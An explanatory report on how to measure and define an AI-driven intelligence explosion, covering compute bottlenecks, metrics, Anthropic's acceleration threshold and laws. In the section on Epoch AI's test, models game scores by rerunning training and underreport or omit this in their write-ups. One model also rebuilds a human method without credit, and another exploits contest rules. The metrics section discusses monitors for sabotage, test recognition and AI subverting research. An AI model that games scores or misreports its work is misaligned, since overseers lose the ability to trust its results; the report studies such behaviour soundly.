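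The Decoder reports that the time has fallen from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, through 82 recorded improvements. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed. At that rate, the 33-fold improvement would have taken roughly 5,600 hours, or about three years of one person's full-time work. METR considers the figure very uncertain. Most of the work went into ideas that failed, which don't appear in the public record.

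AI agents had made only small contributions by then, but the contest is still useful for tracking their progress because anyone can see whether their share of the gains is rising. If agents began to supply most of the improvements and the record also fell faster than before, that would be much stronger evidence that AI had caused the acceleration than a benchmark trend could provide.

It is hard to decide how much credit an agent deserves for an improvement, because it may have applied a method that people had already published, perhaps one in its training data. METR also warned in July 2026 that reports of AI contributions to problems like this are biased towards successes. An agent that finds one improvement after a thousand failed attempts may have cost more than a person would have. One small model is also a poor sample of AI research, since methods that help it may not help a leading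 model.

### Which evidence is strongest

The table ranks the methods by how firmly they can establish that AI is the cause.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | How much AI speeds up particular work | Participants avoid working without AI, and the result says little about overall progress |
| Investigation inside a company | Whether overall progress sped up, and which causes fit the company's records | The division between causes is a judgement, and outsiders may be unable to check it |
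| Public contest | Which improvements people and AI each contributed | Covers one narrow problem and omits most failures |
| Amount of code, with an economic model | A rough labour uplift | Depends on the quality and value of the extra code |
| Staff survey | Whether people feel that AI helps them more than before | People misjudge their speed and answer different questions |
| Trends in benchmarks or discoveries | Whether progress sped up | Gives almost no information about the cause |

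An investigation inside a company may still be more useful than a trial for applying the definition of an intelligence explosion, because it is the only one of these methods that can cover both the overall pace of progress and its cause. METR's assessment is therefore the best evidence so far, although its central claim about the cause depends on material the public can't see.

A company could combine the two methods by giving each new model to its research teams at different times, in random order. If the teams that received the model first soon found more improvements than the other teams did with the same compute, the model would be the likely cause. The company could then check whether those improvements were large enough to explain the faster progress of its next generation of models. A new training method like the one behind the 2024 speed-up would not produce the same pattern, because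 every team could use it whether or not it had the new model.

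## Whether an AI-driven acceleration would last

Suppose AI doubles a company's pace of progress for one year and the pace then falls back to normal. The company stays a year ahead of its old trend, but the lead stops growing. If the acceleration instead sustains itself, the lead grows every year. The faster year can count as an intelligence explosion under a definition based on speed, provided it is fast enough, but whether it meets a definition that requires a self-sustaining loop depends on what happens afterwards.

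It is unclear how long an acceleration must last to count as an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli writes the requirement as a mathematical limit, in which the growth rate must keep rising in proportion as the technology improves without end. This separates a lasting acceleration from a temporary one in a model, but no real acceleration could meet the requirement because no real technology improves without end. The earlier test, whether a 1% improvement in software speeds up further improvement by more than 1%, applies only at a given moment. A practical definition could require the feedback loop to pass that test over a stated range, such as a hundredfold gain in software efficiency.

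Whether the loop gets that far depends on what runs short. Cunningham and colleagues treat a shortage as weakening the link between better AI and faster improvement, so it can end an acceleration while progress continues. A shortage that weakens the link enough from the start would prevent an explosion. A milder one might only delay it, and one that appears after several rounds of improvement would end it early. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no clear bottleneck at Anthropic. However, a limit that matters when progress is ten times its normal pace may not be noticeable when progress is only twice as fast as normal.

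### Compute for experiments

If AI gave a company a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power for testing ideas. Whether the extra researchers would still be useful depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to estimate this from the behaviour of AI companies.

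Economists measure it with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). With equal weights on the two inputs, the formula is

*research input = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ*

When σ is 1, research input is the square root of the product of compute and labour. The table holds compute at 1 and increases only labour.

| Labour | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
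| Research input if σ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Research input if σ = 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| Research input if σ = 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

If σ is 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research output, but if σ is 2, choosing experiments carefully can make up for running few of them.

The returns to research effort, *r*, needed for a software-driven explosion depend on σ. If σ is above 1, the threshold is still *r* = 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight in research, so with a weight of one third it has to exceed 3. If σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI.

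To estimate σ, they look at how companies responded as computing power became cheaper relative to staff. Their equation is

*log(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)*

If wages double relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2, because 4 = 2². The data consist of 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. The estimate of σ is 2.58, so compute and labour look like good substitutes.

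Their second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that useful experiments must grow in size with a company's largest models, so it measures the supply of experiments as research compute divided by training compute. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

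An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same while compute becomes 10 times cheaper, and research compute per employee and the largest training runs both grow 100-fold. Measured in raw compute, the company responded to a tenfold fall in price by using 100 times as much per employee, so σ is 2. But each near-frontier experiment now needs 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 10 times as much. The company still runs as many of these experiments per employee as before, so it hasn't replaced any of them with labour despite the higher cost, and σ is 0.

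Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. One way of calculating compute prices lowers the first estimate to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, although they describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar.

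More data of the same kind would not settle which version is right, because the versions differ on whether useful experiments must grow with frontier training runs. Chan and colleagues consider this unresolved. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at very large scales, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones, and more research might improve the extrapolation. If a company can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth the size of its largest run, it can do a thousand times as many as it could at full size. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

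Moving chips from training to experiments would help only once, because there would then be little left to move. Under the assumed ratio, research gets one chip in four. If a company reversed the split, it would have three times the research compute and its largest training runs would be a third of the size, so it could run nine times as many near-frontier experiments.

If the second version is right, scarce compute would prevent a software-driven explosion. AI could still bring a one-off gain by choosing experiments better, and a broader feedback loop that includes chip production could continue as fast as new data centres are built. The most useful measurement would be the size of the smallest experiment that reliably predicts what works at full scale. A company could measure this by finding, for each method it has adopted, the smallest test that would have identified it. If those tests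 stayed the same size while the company's training runs grew tenfold, compute would be a much weaker limit than the second version implies.

### Work that AI still does poorly

Chips are no help with research tasks that only people can do. By Amdahl's law, those tasks put a ceiling on the speed-up. The ceiling in Tadepalli's model is higher, because plenty of one kind of research work can partly make up for a shortage of another:

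*most research possible, relative to people alone = (share of tasks only people can do)^(−1 ÷ (1 − s))*

Here *s* is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. With *s* at 0, the formula gives the same limits as Amdahl's law. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which raises the maximum speed-up from 2 times to about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks, and from 10 times to about 370 times when it can do 90%. Research could therefore speed up greatly even if AI could never do the last tenth of tasks, but the acceleration would not sustain itself forever unless the share of tasks AI can't do kept shrinking.

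Inventing new methods could be part of sustaining an AI-driven acceleration. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each to devise a new technique for *post-training*, the stage after a model's main training run. The models had no internet access and had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this technique.

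GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if we ignore that it made training much slower. Even this gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would raise their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, while Sol left them out of its own. If people have to check every discovery that AI reports, progress still depends on them even when AI does the rest of the work.

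Newer models that probably had the paper in their training data did better but still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method, without crediting it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch AI gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble both coming up with the idea and making it work once they knew it.

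The comparison sets a high bar for the models because Epoch AI chose a human invention that had succeeded, and we don't know how many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would have found anything as good. It also covers only one invention. Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents whole research projects instead. The agents had to answer the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model's data have changed in character. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time for each question. The people who had spent months on the same questions then graded the results.

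The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak tests, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer that the agents could consult never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats when they needed to rethink the research. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software, failed in nearly all the same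 ways.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan, who regard AI as a normal technology, also helped lead the study. Still, neither paper came close to acceptance, and the team has released the reviews for others to judge.

A more important uncertainty is how much leading AI development depends on this kind of open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. Agents do much better when they have a well-defined score to improve. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 beat the best known solution in a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible, though it also exploited the rules. The AI company Prime Intellect found large differences between models in how well they chose, ran and interpreted experiments, but none of its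 autonomous runs produced a fundamentally new method. If most AI progress comes from accumulating modest improvements to known methods, a self-improvement loop could make a lot of progress without much originality.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Evidence on newer models comes from different tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on skills relevant to AI research. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue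 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

If AI never acquired this judgement, the acceleration would end as research approached the maximum speed that the remaining human work allows. If AI acquired it slowly, an explosion would come later. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by repeating the test with unpublished questions on every generation of models, and on human teams with the same budget for comparison. If several generations improved at engineering but kept abandoning good ideas too early, that would suggest that the human share of research had stopped shrinking.

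### Training runs and the limits of parallel work

A main training run can take three months or more, so even if every other step became instantaneous, a company could complete only about four a year. To progress at ten times its normal pace, it would need two and a half normal years of progress from each run. If software efficiency normally triples every year, that means a gain of about 16-fold per run (3^2.5). That would be a large gain for one generation of models, but the length of a training run doesn't rule it out.

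Chan and colleagues also suggest two ways around the wait. A company could improve the same model repeatedly through post-training, or it could use more efficient methods to shorten its training runs. A threefold gain in efficiency would let it train an equally capable model in one month instead of three, although the gain would then go toward saving time rather than training a better model. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these approaches can go.

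Long training runs are therefore more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent one. A company can find out how much these runs matter by tracking its generation times, as Ord recommends, and how much each model improves on the last. If the generation times stop falling and the improvements stop growing, the acceleration has ended.

A less familiar constraint is the amount of research that can usefully happen at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts from the premise that duplicating work adds less in research than in manufacturing. A manufacturer that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output, but two research teams that independently write the same algorithm achieve little more than one team would.

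Trammell argues that useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. The usual growth model has no such constraint. Anthropic's agent teams are an example of parallelization technology because they let one project make good use of more computing power.

Part of the constraint comes from experiments in which later calculations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments in parallel but don't shorten any single sequence of calculations. Researchers also can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Even if each parameter of a ten-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store. The rest of the constraint is coordination, since a million AI researchers need a million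 worthwhile things to do and a way to learn from one another's results.

The effect on an explosion depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. The earlier growth model gives a rough idea, though the numbers are not Trammell's. Suppose that *λ* is 1, *β* is about 0.72 and every doubling of software quality doubles the number of AI researchers. Suppose also that there are already more researchers than the company can coordinate.

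| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of software quality | Time each doubling takes, relative to the last |
|---|---|
| 100% | 82% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 65% | 100% |
| 50% | 110% |

If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of researchers, the loop accelerates as it would without a ceiling. If it rises 80% as fast, the loop still accelerates, but more slowly. At about 65%, progress is only exponential, and below that it slows over time. The same estimate of *r* is compatible with all four rows, so data on past returns to research aren't enough on their own to determine whether an acceleration would last.

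Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to an explosion. AI systems doing research are easier to coordinate than people because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. He expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. If so, the ceiling might not matter until the explosion was well under way, when it could slow it or end it early. Salvaggio objects that copies of one model may repeat one another's ideas, but Trammell expects companies to train AI teams that eventually think more diversely than human teams.

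To measure the ceiling, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for the same length of time. Researchers could see how many agents can work on the problem before extra ones mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Fixing the time helps separate the effects of crowding from those of ideas getting harder to find. But the result might not apply to frontier research, where experiments take much longer and mistakes waste far more resources.

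### Slow feedback from the world

A computer can check the answer to Trammell's proposed problem. Whether data runs short depends largely on how many of the abilities AI needs can be checked this way. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, new internet text will probably appear too slowly for AI to keep improving even at today's pace. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for AI systems that outperform them. In mathematics and coding, models can instead practise on problems with checkable answers.

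The time each check takes then matters. A model can try something, see the result and adjust 1,440 times a day if each check takes one minute, but only once a year if the result is whether patients are healthier a year later. A company with more chips can make more attempts at once, but it still has to wait a year to learn from any of them.

Chan and colleagues put AI research on the fast side, since agents can quickly test whether a change helps. That is true of work on making training faster. But Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is slow to confirm, which makes it harder to train AI to do that work by reinforcement learning. A company may not know whether a direction was worthwhile until it has trained a full-scale model months later.

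A reliable automatic judge of research would remove much of this delay, because models could practise producing work that the judge approved. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study offer some hope, since they found many of the same flaws as the human experts. But both papers they reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The AI reviewers also gave serious flaws about the same prominence as minor ones. A better test would be whether they could tell the strong papers from the weak ones in a mix of unpublished work.

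Slow feedback would also matter less if models needed less of it. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game. Reinforcement learning typically takes far more attempts. But a game has clear rules and a result at the end, which most research directions lack.

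A shortage of data therefore looks unlikely to prevent an acceleration in software research, but it could make the acceleration narrow. AI might become superhuman at programming and mathematics long before it did at biology or running a company, which would delay the explosion for anyone who defines AI progress broadly. The shortage could also end the software acceleration early if good research judgement requires slow feedback. Comparing each new model's gains on automatically checked tasks with its gains on tasks that experts grade would show whether judgement is improving too. If only the gains on automatically checked tasks kept growing, practice on those tasks would not be producing the judgement that the loop needs.

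### Several mild limits at once

Several mild bottlenecks could together stop a loop that is only slightly self-sustaining. Suppose the loop's strength is 1.4, where anything above 1 sustains acceleration, and that scarce compute, missing judgement and slow feedback each weaken a different step by 15%. Any one of them reduces the strength to 1.19, any two to 1.01, and all three to 0.86. A researcher who studied each limit separately would find that none could stop the loop alone, and might wrongly conclude that the loop would last.

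The limits don't always multiply. In Trammell's model, useful research depends only on the scarcer of research effort and coordination, so a shortage of one hides a shortage of the other. A company that bought more chips to run more AI researchers might see no benefit, because it could not coordinate the ones it already had.

Both possibilities make it important to know how far the loop's strength exceeds what it needs to sustain acceleration. In Tadepalli's simulations, none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The simulations don't account for a shortage of experimental compute, and including one might eliminate some of the explosions. Measuring the separate limits would also give earlier warning than watching benchmark scores, which METR describes as a lagging measure because they change only after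 a company has built the gains into a model.

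## Recognising the start: indicators, company thresholds and laws

Like benchmark scores, most of what an AI company can count about its own automation shows changes only after they have happened. Anyone who has to act on a definition of an intelligence explosion therefore needs to decide in advance what to measure and how much certainty to require.

### Fourteen possible measurements

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies, governments and independent researchers to track. Some show how much of the research AI systems do, and others show how fast AI is progressing. The rest concern the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Several metrics serve more than one purpose, so the grouping in the table is approximate.

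| Purpose | Metric | Who holds the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of automation | Scores on tests of AI research skills | Companies, and outside testers for released models | Test tasks are tidier than real research, and answers leak into training data |
| | How researchers spend their time | Companies | Time may shift because priorities changed |
| | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Companies | Staff may play down AI's role |
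| | Actions AI may take without approval | Companies | Human approval may be a formality |
| | Number of researchers | Companies; outsiders can estimate it | It may keep rising until automation is nearly complete |
| | How compute is divided between uses | Companies; outsiders can make rough estimates | Customer demand and efficiency gains also change it |
| | Compute's share of research spending | Companies | Larger training runs and dearer chips also raise it |
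| Pace of progress | Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Companies | It doesn't show the cause, or the best score possible |
| | Trials that compare people, AI and mixed teams | Whoever runs the trial | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
| | Productivity gains that staff report | Companies | People misjudge their own speed |
| Oversight | Whether monitors catch sabotage that testers request | Companies | AI may behave differently when nobody has asked for sabotage |
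| | Tests for misaligned behaviour | Companies and outside testers | Models may recognise a test and behave better |
| | Defects in AI's work | Companies | Checks may catch human errors more reliably than AI errors |
| | Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Companies | Nobody counts the attempts that escape notice |

Companies hold nearly all of this data. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for some of the more sensitive figures, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Outsiders would struggle to check these reports, and a company might understate its automation if it feared regulation or overstate it if it were about to sell shares.

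Accurate figures can also be ambiguous. Compute's share of research spending should rise as AI takes over work from paid staff, but it can also rise because chips become more expensive. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on compute and $1 billion on everything else, so compute's share is 75%. If chip prices rise by a third, the same compute costs $4 billion and the share rises to 80%, although AI does no more of the work. The split of compute between the company and its customers can help identify the cause. If the company's own use of AI agents grows faster than its customers' use, automation is a better explanation than general growth.

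Measured efficiency can also rise without a new idea, because some improvements work better at larger scales. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older network design, at one small scale, and 26 times as efficient when the scale was 30 times as large.

Metrics for the extent of automation might barely change at the most important moment, when AI takes over the last of the research from people. If people were doing only 5% of the research, AI's share rises by just five percentage points, even though human labour no longer limits the pace.

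None of the 14 metrics directly tests whether a feedback loop sustains itself. To test this, a company would have to record its efficiency gains over several generations of models, and the staff and chips used for each generation.

Tests of research skills can give the earliest warning, because a company can't use an ability before its models have it. But these tests are becoming less useful. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of all Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations by early 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues found in November that the skills relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

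### The same data, four explanations

Better data might not produce agreement. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a closed-door workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but disagreed widely about how likely it was and whether AI progress would accelerate or level off.

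Participants often misunderstood each other because they had different ideas of how automation works. Toner and colleagues describe four of these ideas. A hypothetical example shows why it is hard to choose between them. Over a year, AI's share of a company's research tasks rises from 50% to 60%, and the pace of progress rises from 2 to 2.5 times what it would be without AI.

| Picture | Explanation of the figures | Expectation |
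|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each improvement helps AI take over more of the work | AI's share approaches 100%, and research becomes 10, 100 and then 1,000 times as productive |
| Fizzle | AI is taking over more work, but further improvements need more effort | AI's share keeps rising while its capabilities level off |
| Amdahl's law | The 40% of tasks left to people limits the pace to 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 | AI runs out of tasks that suit it, and the pace stops rising |
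| Expanding pie | People have moved to new kinds of work that AI can't do | Progress may be very fast, but people remain essential |

All four fit the figures, but they differ about what happens next, and supporters of each can explain a disappointing result. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI models that struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could attribute this to a lack of general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a rapid catch-up. Likewise, a rising share of automated tasks might be the start of an explosion, or AI might just be finishing the tasks that are easiest to specify and check.

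Toner and colleagues conclude that an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. This is convincing for a single year of data but less so over several years, because the competing views lead to different predictions, and explaining away failed predictions becomes less plausible each time. People who disagree could make the data more useful by writing down now what they expect the share and the pace to be in a year.

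The workshop also produced a "ladder" of research skills, rising from engineering to running experiments, generating ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. They suggest timing how long AI takes to get from each rung to the next, because direct evidence about the top rung may appear only shortly before full automation. Since then, Epoch AI's test of whether AI can invent a training method and the open-ended projects set by Kirgis and colleagues have begun to cover the upper rungs.

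Another of the workshop's indicators is the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it has released. A growing gap could mean that the company values its best model more for doing research than for selling. It would also leave outsiders with a more outdated picture of what AI can do. Toner and colleagues warn that progress inside a company could accelerate enormously, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside it.

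### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires the pace of progress to double, with AI as a plausible cause. There was still a dispute about whether the company had met this threshold, even though the definition includes a number.

Anthropic released its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. Brinsa quotes a less definite statement by Anthropic from the private version of the report: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

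On 2 November Anthropic told investors in its amended share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* that the company had not concluded that any current model exceeded the threshold and was still assessing the data. On 5 November METR published its review of the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The next day Cotra judged that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and had not seen the redacted evidence.

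On 9 November, Anthropic published a system card, a document about a model's abilities and safety, for Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, the company said it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". But the next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

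Three ambiguities explain most of the disagreement. One is the baseline against which progress is measured. In August, Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI. The threshold refers to the company's expected rate of progress and its fastest rate over an extended period before AI contributed much. METR measured progress against the period from March 2024 to October 2025. An earlier version of the policy, which Chan and colleagues quote, used AI progress between 2018 and 2024.

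The choice of baseline can determine whether a company passes the threshold. METR's main estimate put Anthropic's current pace at 1.9 times the earlier pace. If AI had already raised that earlier pace by 10%, the current pace is 1.9 × 1.1 = 2.09 times what it would have been without AI's help, which is just above the threshold. But if Anthropic had once kept up a pace 20% above METR's baseline without much help from AI, the current pace is only 1.9 ÷ 1.2 = 1.58 times the company's previous best, which is below the threshold.

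Rounding also mattered. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". A simple calculation supports METR. If the central estimate is 1.97, with a 95% range from about 1.5 to 2.6 and errors equally likely in either direction, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 46%. If the estimate were 2.03, the chance would be about 54%. An estimate this uncertain can't show which side of 2 the company is on, so "not yet by a factor of 2" sounds more definite than the evidence was.

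The last ambiguity is whether the pace must be **observed or can be expected**. Anthropic's policy allows either. In August the company described its current research, and in November it relied on its expectations. The change from "may imminently meet" to "met" took eight days, but the company's research may not have sped up in that time.

Counting expectations gives earlier warning but makes the threshold depend on forecasts that have been changing quickly. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic put the factor at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's assessment.

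The cause of the acceleration played little part in the dispute, because METR's estimate of AI's contribution easily meets the policy's low standard of proof. Under a stricter standard, the cause would probably have become a fourth point of disagreement.

### What laws and forecasts count

A legal threshold has to work for people who don't trust each other, unlike one that a company sets and interprets itself. Lorica considers the definition of AI-driven self-improvement one of the main questions in regulating leading AI companies.

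California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies whether or not anyone has shown that AI progress has accelerated. It requires each large developer to describe how it assesses and manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This covers the right activity, because a software-driven explosion would begin with developers' internal use of their models.

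But a company could satisfy this clause by describing its approach, without revealing its pace of progress or how much research its AI does. Toner and colleagues similarly criticise early transparency laws for not focusing on indicators of automation. Public knowledge therefore depends mostly on what companies choose to release. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with disclosing a good deal that it did not have to. Because those disclosures were voluntary, Anthropic could stop making them.

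Proposals in the US Congress go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, *Reason* magazine reported in November 2026. Casar has separately called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

A list of traits is easier to apply than a speed threshold, because an inspector can check one system for a trait without knowing how fast the company used to progress. But the list may also cover systems already in ordinary use, which is *Reason*'s objection to the bill.

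The effect of the narrower ban would depend on how the law defined recursive self-improvement. If the definition covered any contribution by AI to better AI, Anthropic and OpenAI would already be breaking the law, and so would Shopify when its chief executive had an agent improve a model overnight. If it covered only fully autonomous self-improvement, no company is known to be doing that, and a company could comply by having one person approve each training run. To write a workable ban, lawmakers would have to specify how much human involvement is enough, and in which decisions.

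Forecasters need definitions that produce a yes or no by a fixed date. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, looked at Google DeepMind's progress and likely timelines for the major AI companies, and put the chance of "a reported threshold crossing" by late 2027 at roughly 30%. Requiring a report makes the forecast easier to settle, but also makes it depend on what companies disclose. It would miss an explosion that a company kept secret and might count an announcement based only on expectations.

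Anthropic's case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a question had asked whether the company would meet its own threshold by 7 November 2026. The answer would have been no by Anthropic's statements at the time, but yes by Cotra's reading of the same policy. Anthropic's own answer changed to yes three days later.

Some questions avoid the problem by covering only public events. In October 2026 FutureSearch judged it exceptionally unlikely that a new binding legal restriction would take effect before Anthropic priced its shares, with only four to six weeks left. Anyone can check the result, but it doesn't show how fast research is moving.

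As a compromise, forecasters could use published measurements. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's own data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and the research plausibly approaches full automation by the end of that year. Forecasters could ask whether Claude's published share of the research will pass 50% by a certain date. This would measure who does the research rather than how fast it goes, and the question would no longer work if Anthropic stopped publishing the figure or changed its method.

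### Early warning or certainty

An early criterion gives people time to respond but will sometimes produce false alarms, while a later one is more reliable but may not be met until the explosion is well under way.

In the growth model's earlier example of a self-sustaining loop, the pace of software progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. The same figures show when three different criteria would be met, and so roughly how much time is at stake.

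| Criterion | Months after the start | Time left before the tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|
| Pace has doubled | 9.4 | 7.5 months |
| Pace has risen fivefold | 15 | 2 months |
| Pace has been at least fivefold for three months | 18 | None; it comes a month too late |

Waiting for confirmation is riskiest when progress is accelerating, because more progress happens in each month of delay than in the one before. Requiring the pace to last for several months, as OpenAI's Critical threshold does, is a sensible way to protect against false alarms if progress is steady, but in this example it uses up all the time that was left. A slower loop would leave more time under every criterion.

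False alarms are also a problem. An alarm set at 1.5 times the normal pace would have gone off during the speed-up of 2024, when AI was doing little of the research. Requiring AI to be a plausible cause of the speed-up would probably have prevented this. That requirement would help less in telling a one-off doubling from the first doubling of an explosion, since AI could cause either.

How sensitive the criterion should be depends on what happens when it is met. In the simplest case, a precaution is worth taking if

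*probability of an explosion > cost of the precaution ÷ harm it would prevent*

Suppose a pause in training costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if an intelligence explosion had begun. The pause is worth its cost if the probability that one has begun is above 5%. An outside investigation costing $10 million could be worthwhile at a far lower probability, provided a bad result would lead to a pause. It therefore makes sense to use an early criterion for cheap steps, such as reporting and independent investigation, and to require stronger evidence before expensive restrictions.

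Anthropic's threshold is best understood as an early criterion, and METR calls it an early warning threshold. METR saw no contradiction in thinking that the company might have crossed it while the risk was still low. METR had also criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it, a danger that a threshold set at full automation would miss.

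A criterion that requires full autonomy in practice might also never be met. In its 2 November filing, Anthropic said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors fully autonomously without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. If the company keeps to this, it would not meet the criterion however fast its progress became.

With an early criterion, a company may announce that it has crossed the threshold and nothing bad may follow. Its staff and the public may then take the next announcement less seriously, and the company may be tempted to move the threshold. Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise a definition. Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions of its policy that took effect between 29 April and 8 July. Outsiders could judge such changes more easily if each company published its threshold together with the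 baseline figures it would use to decide whether it had crossed it and the steps it would then take.
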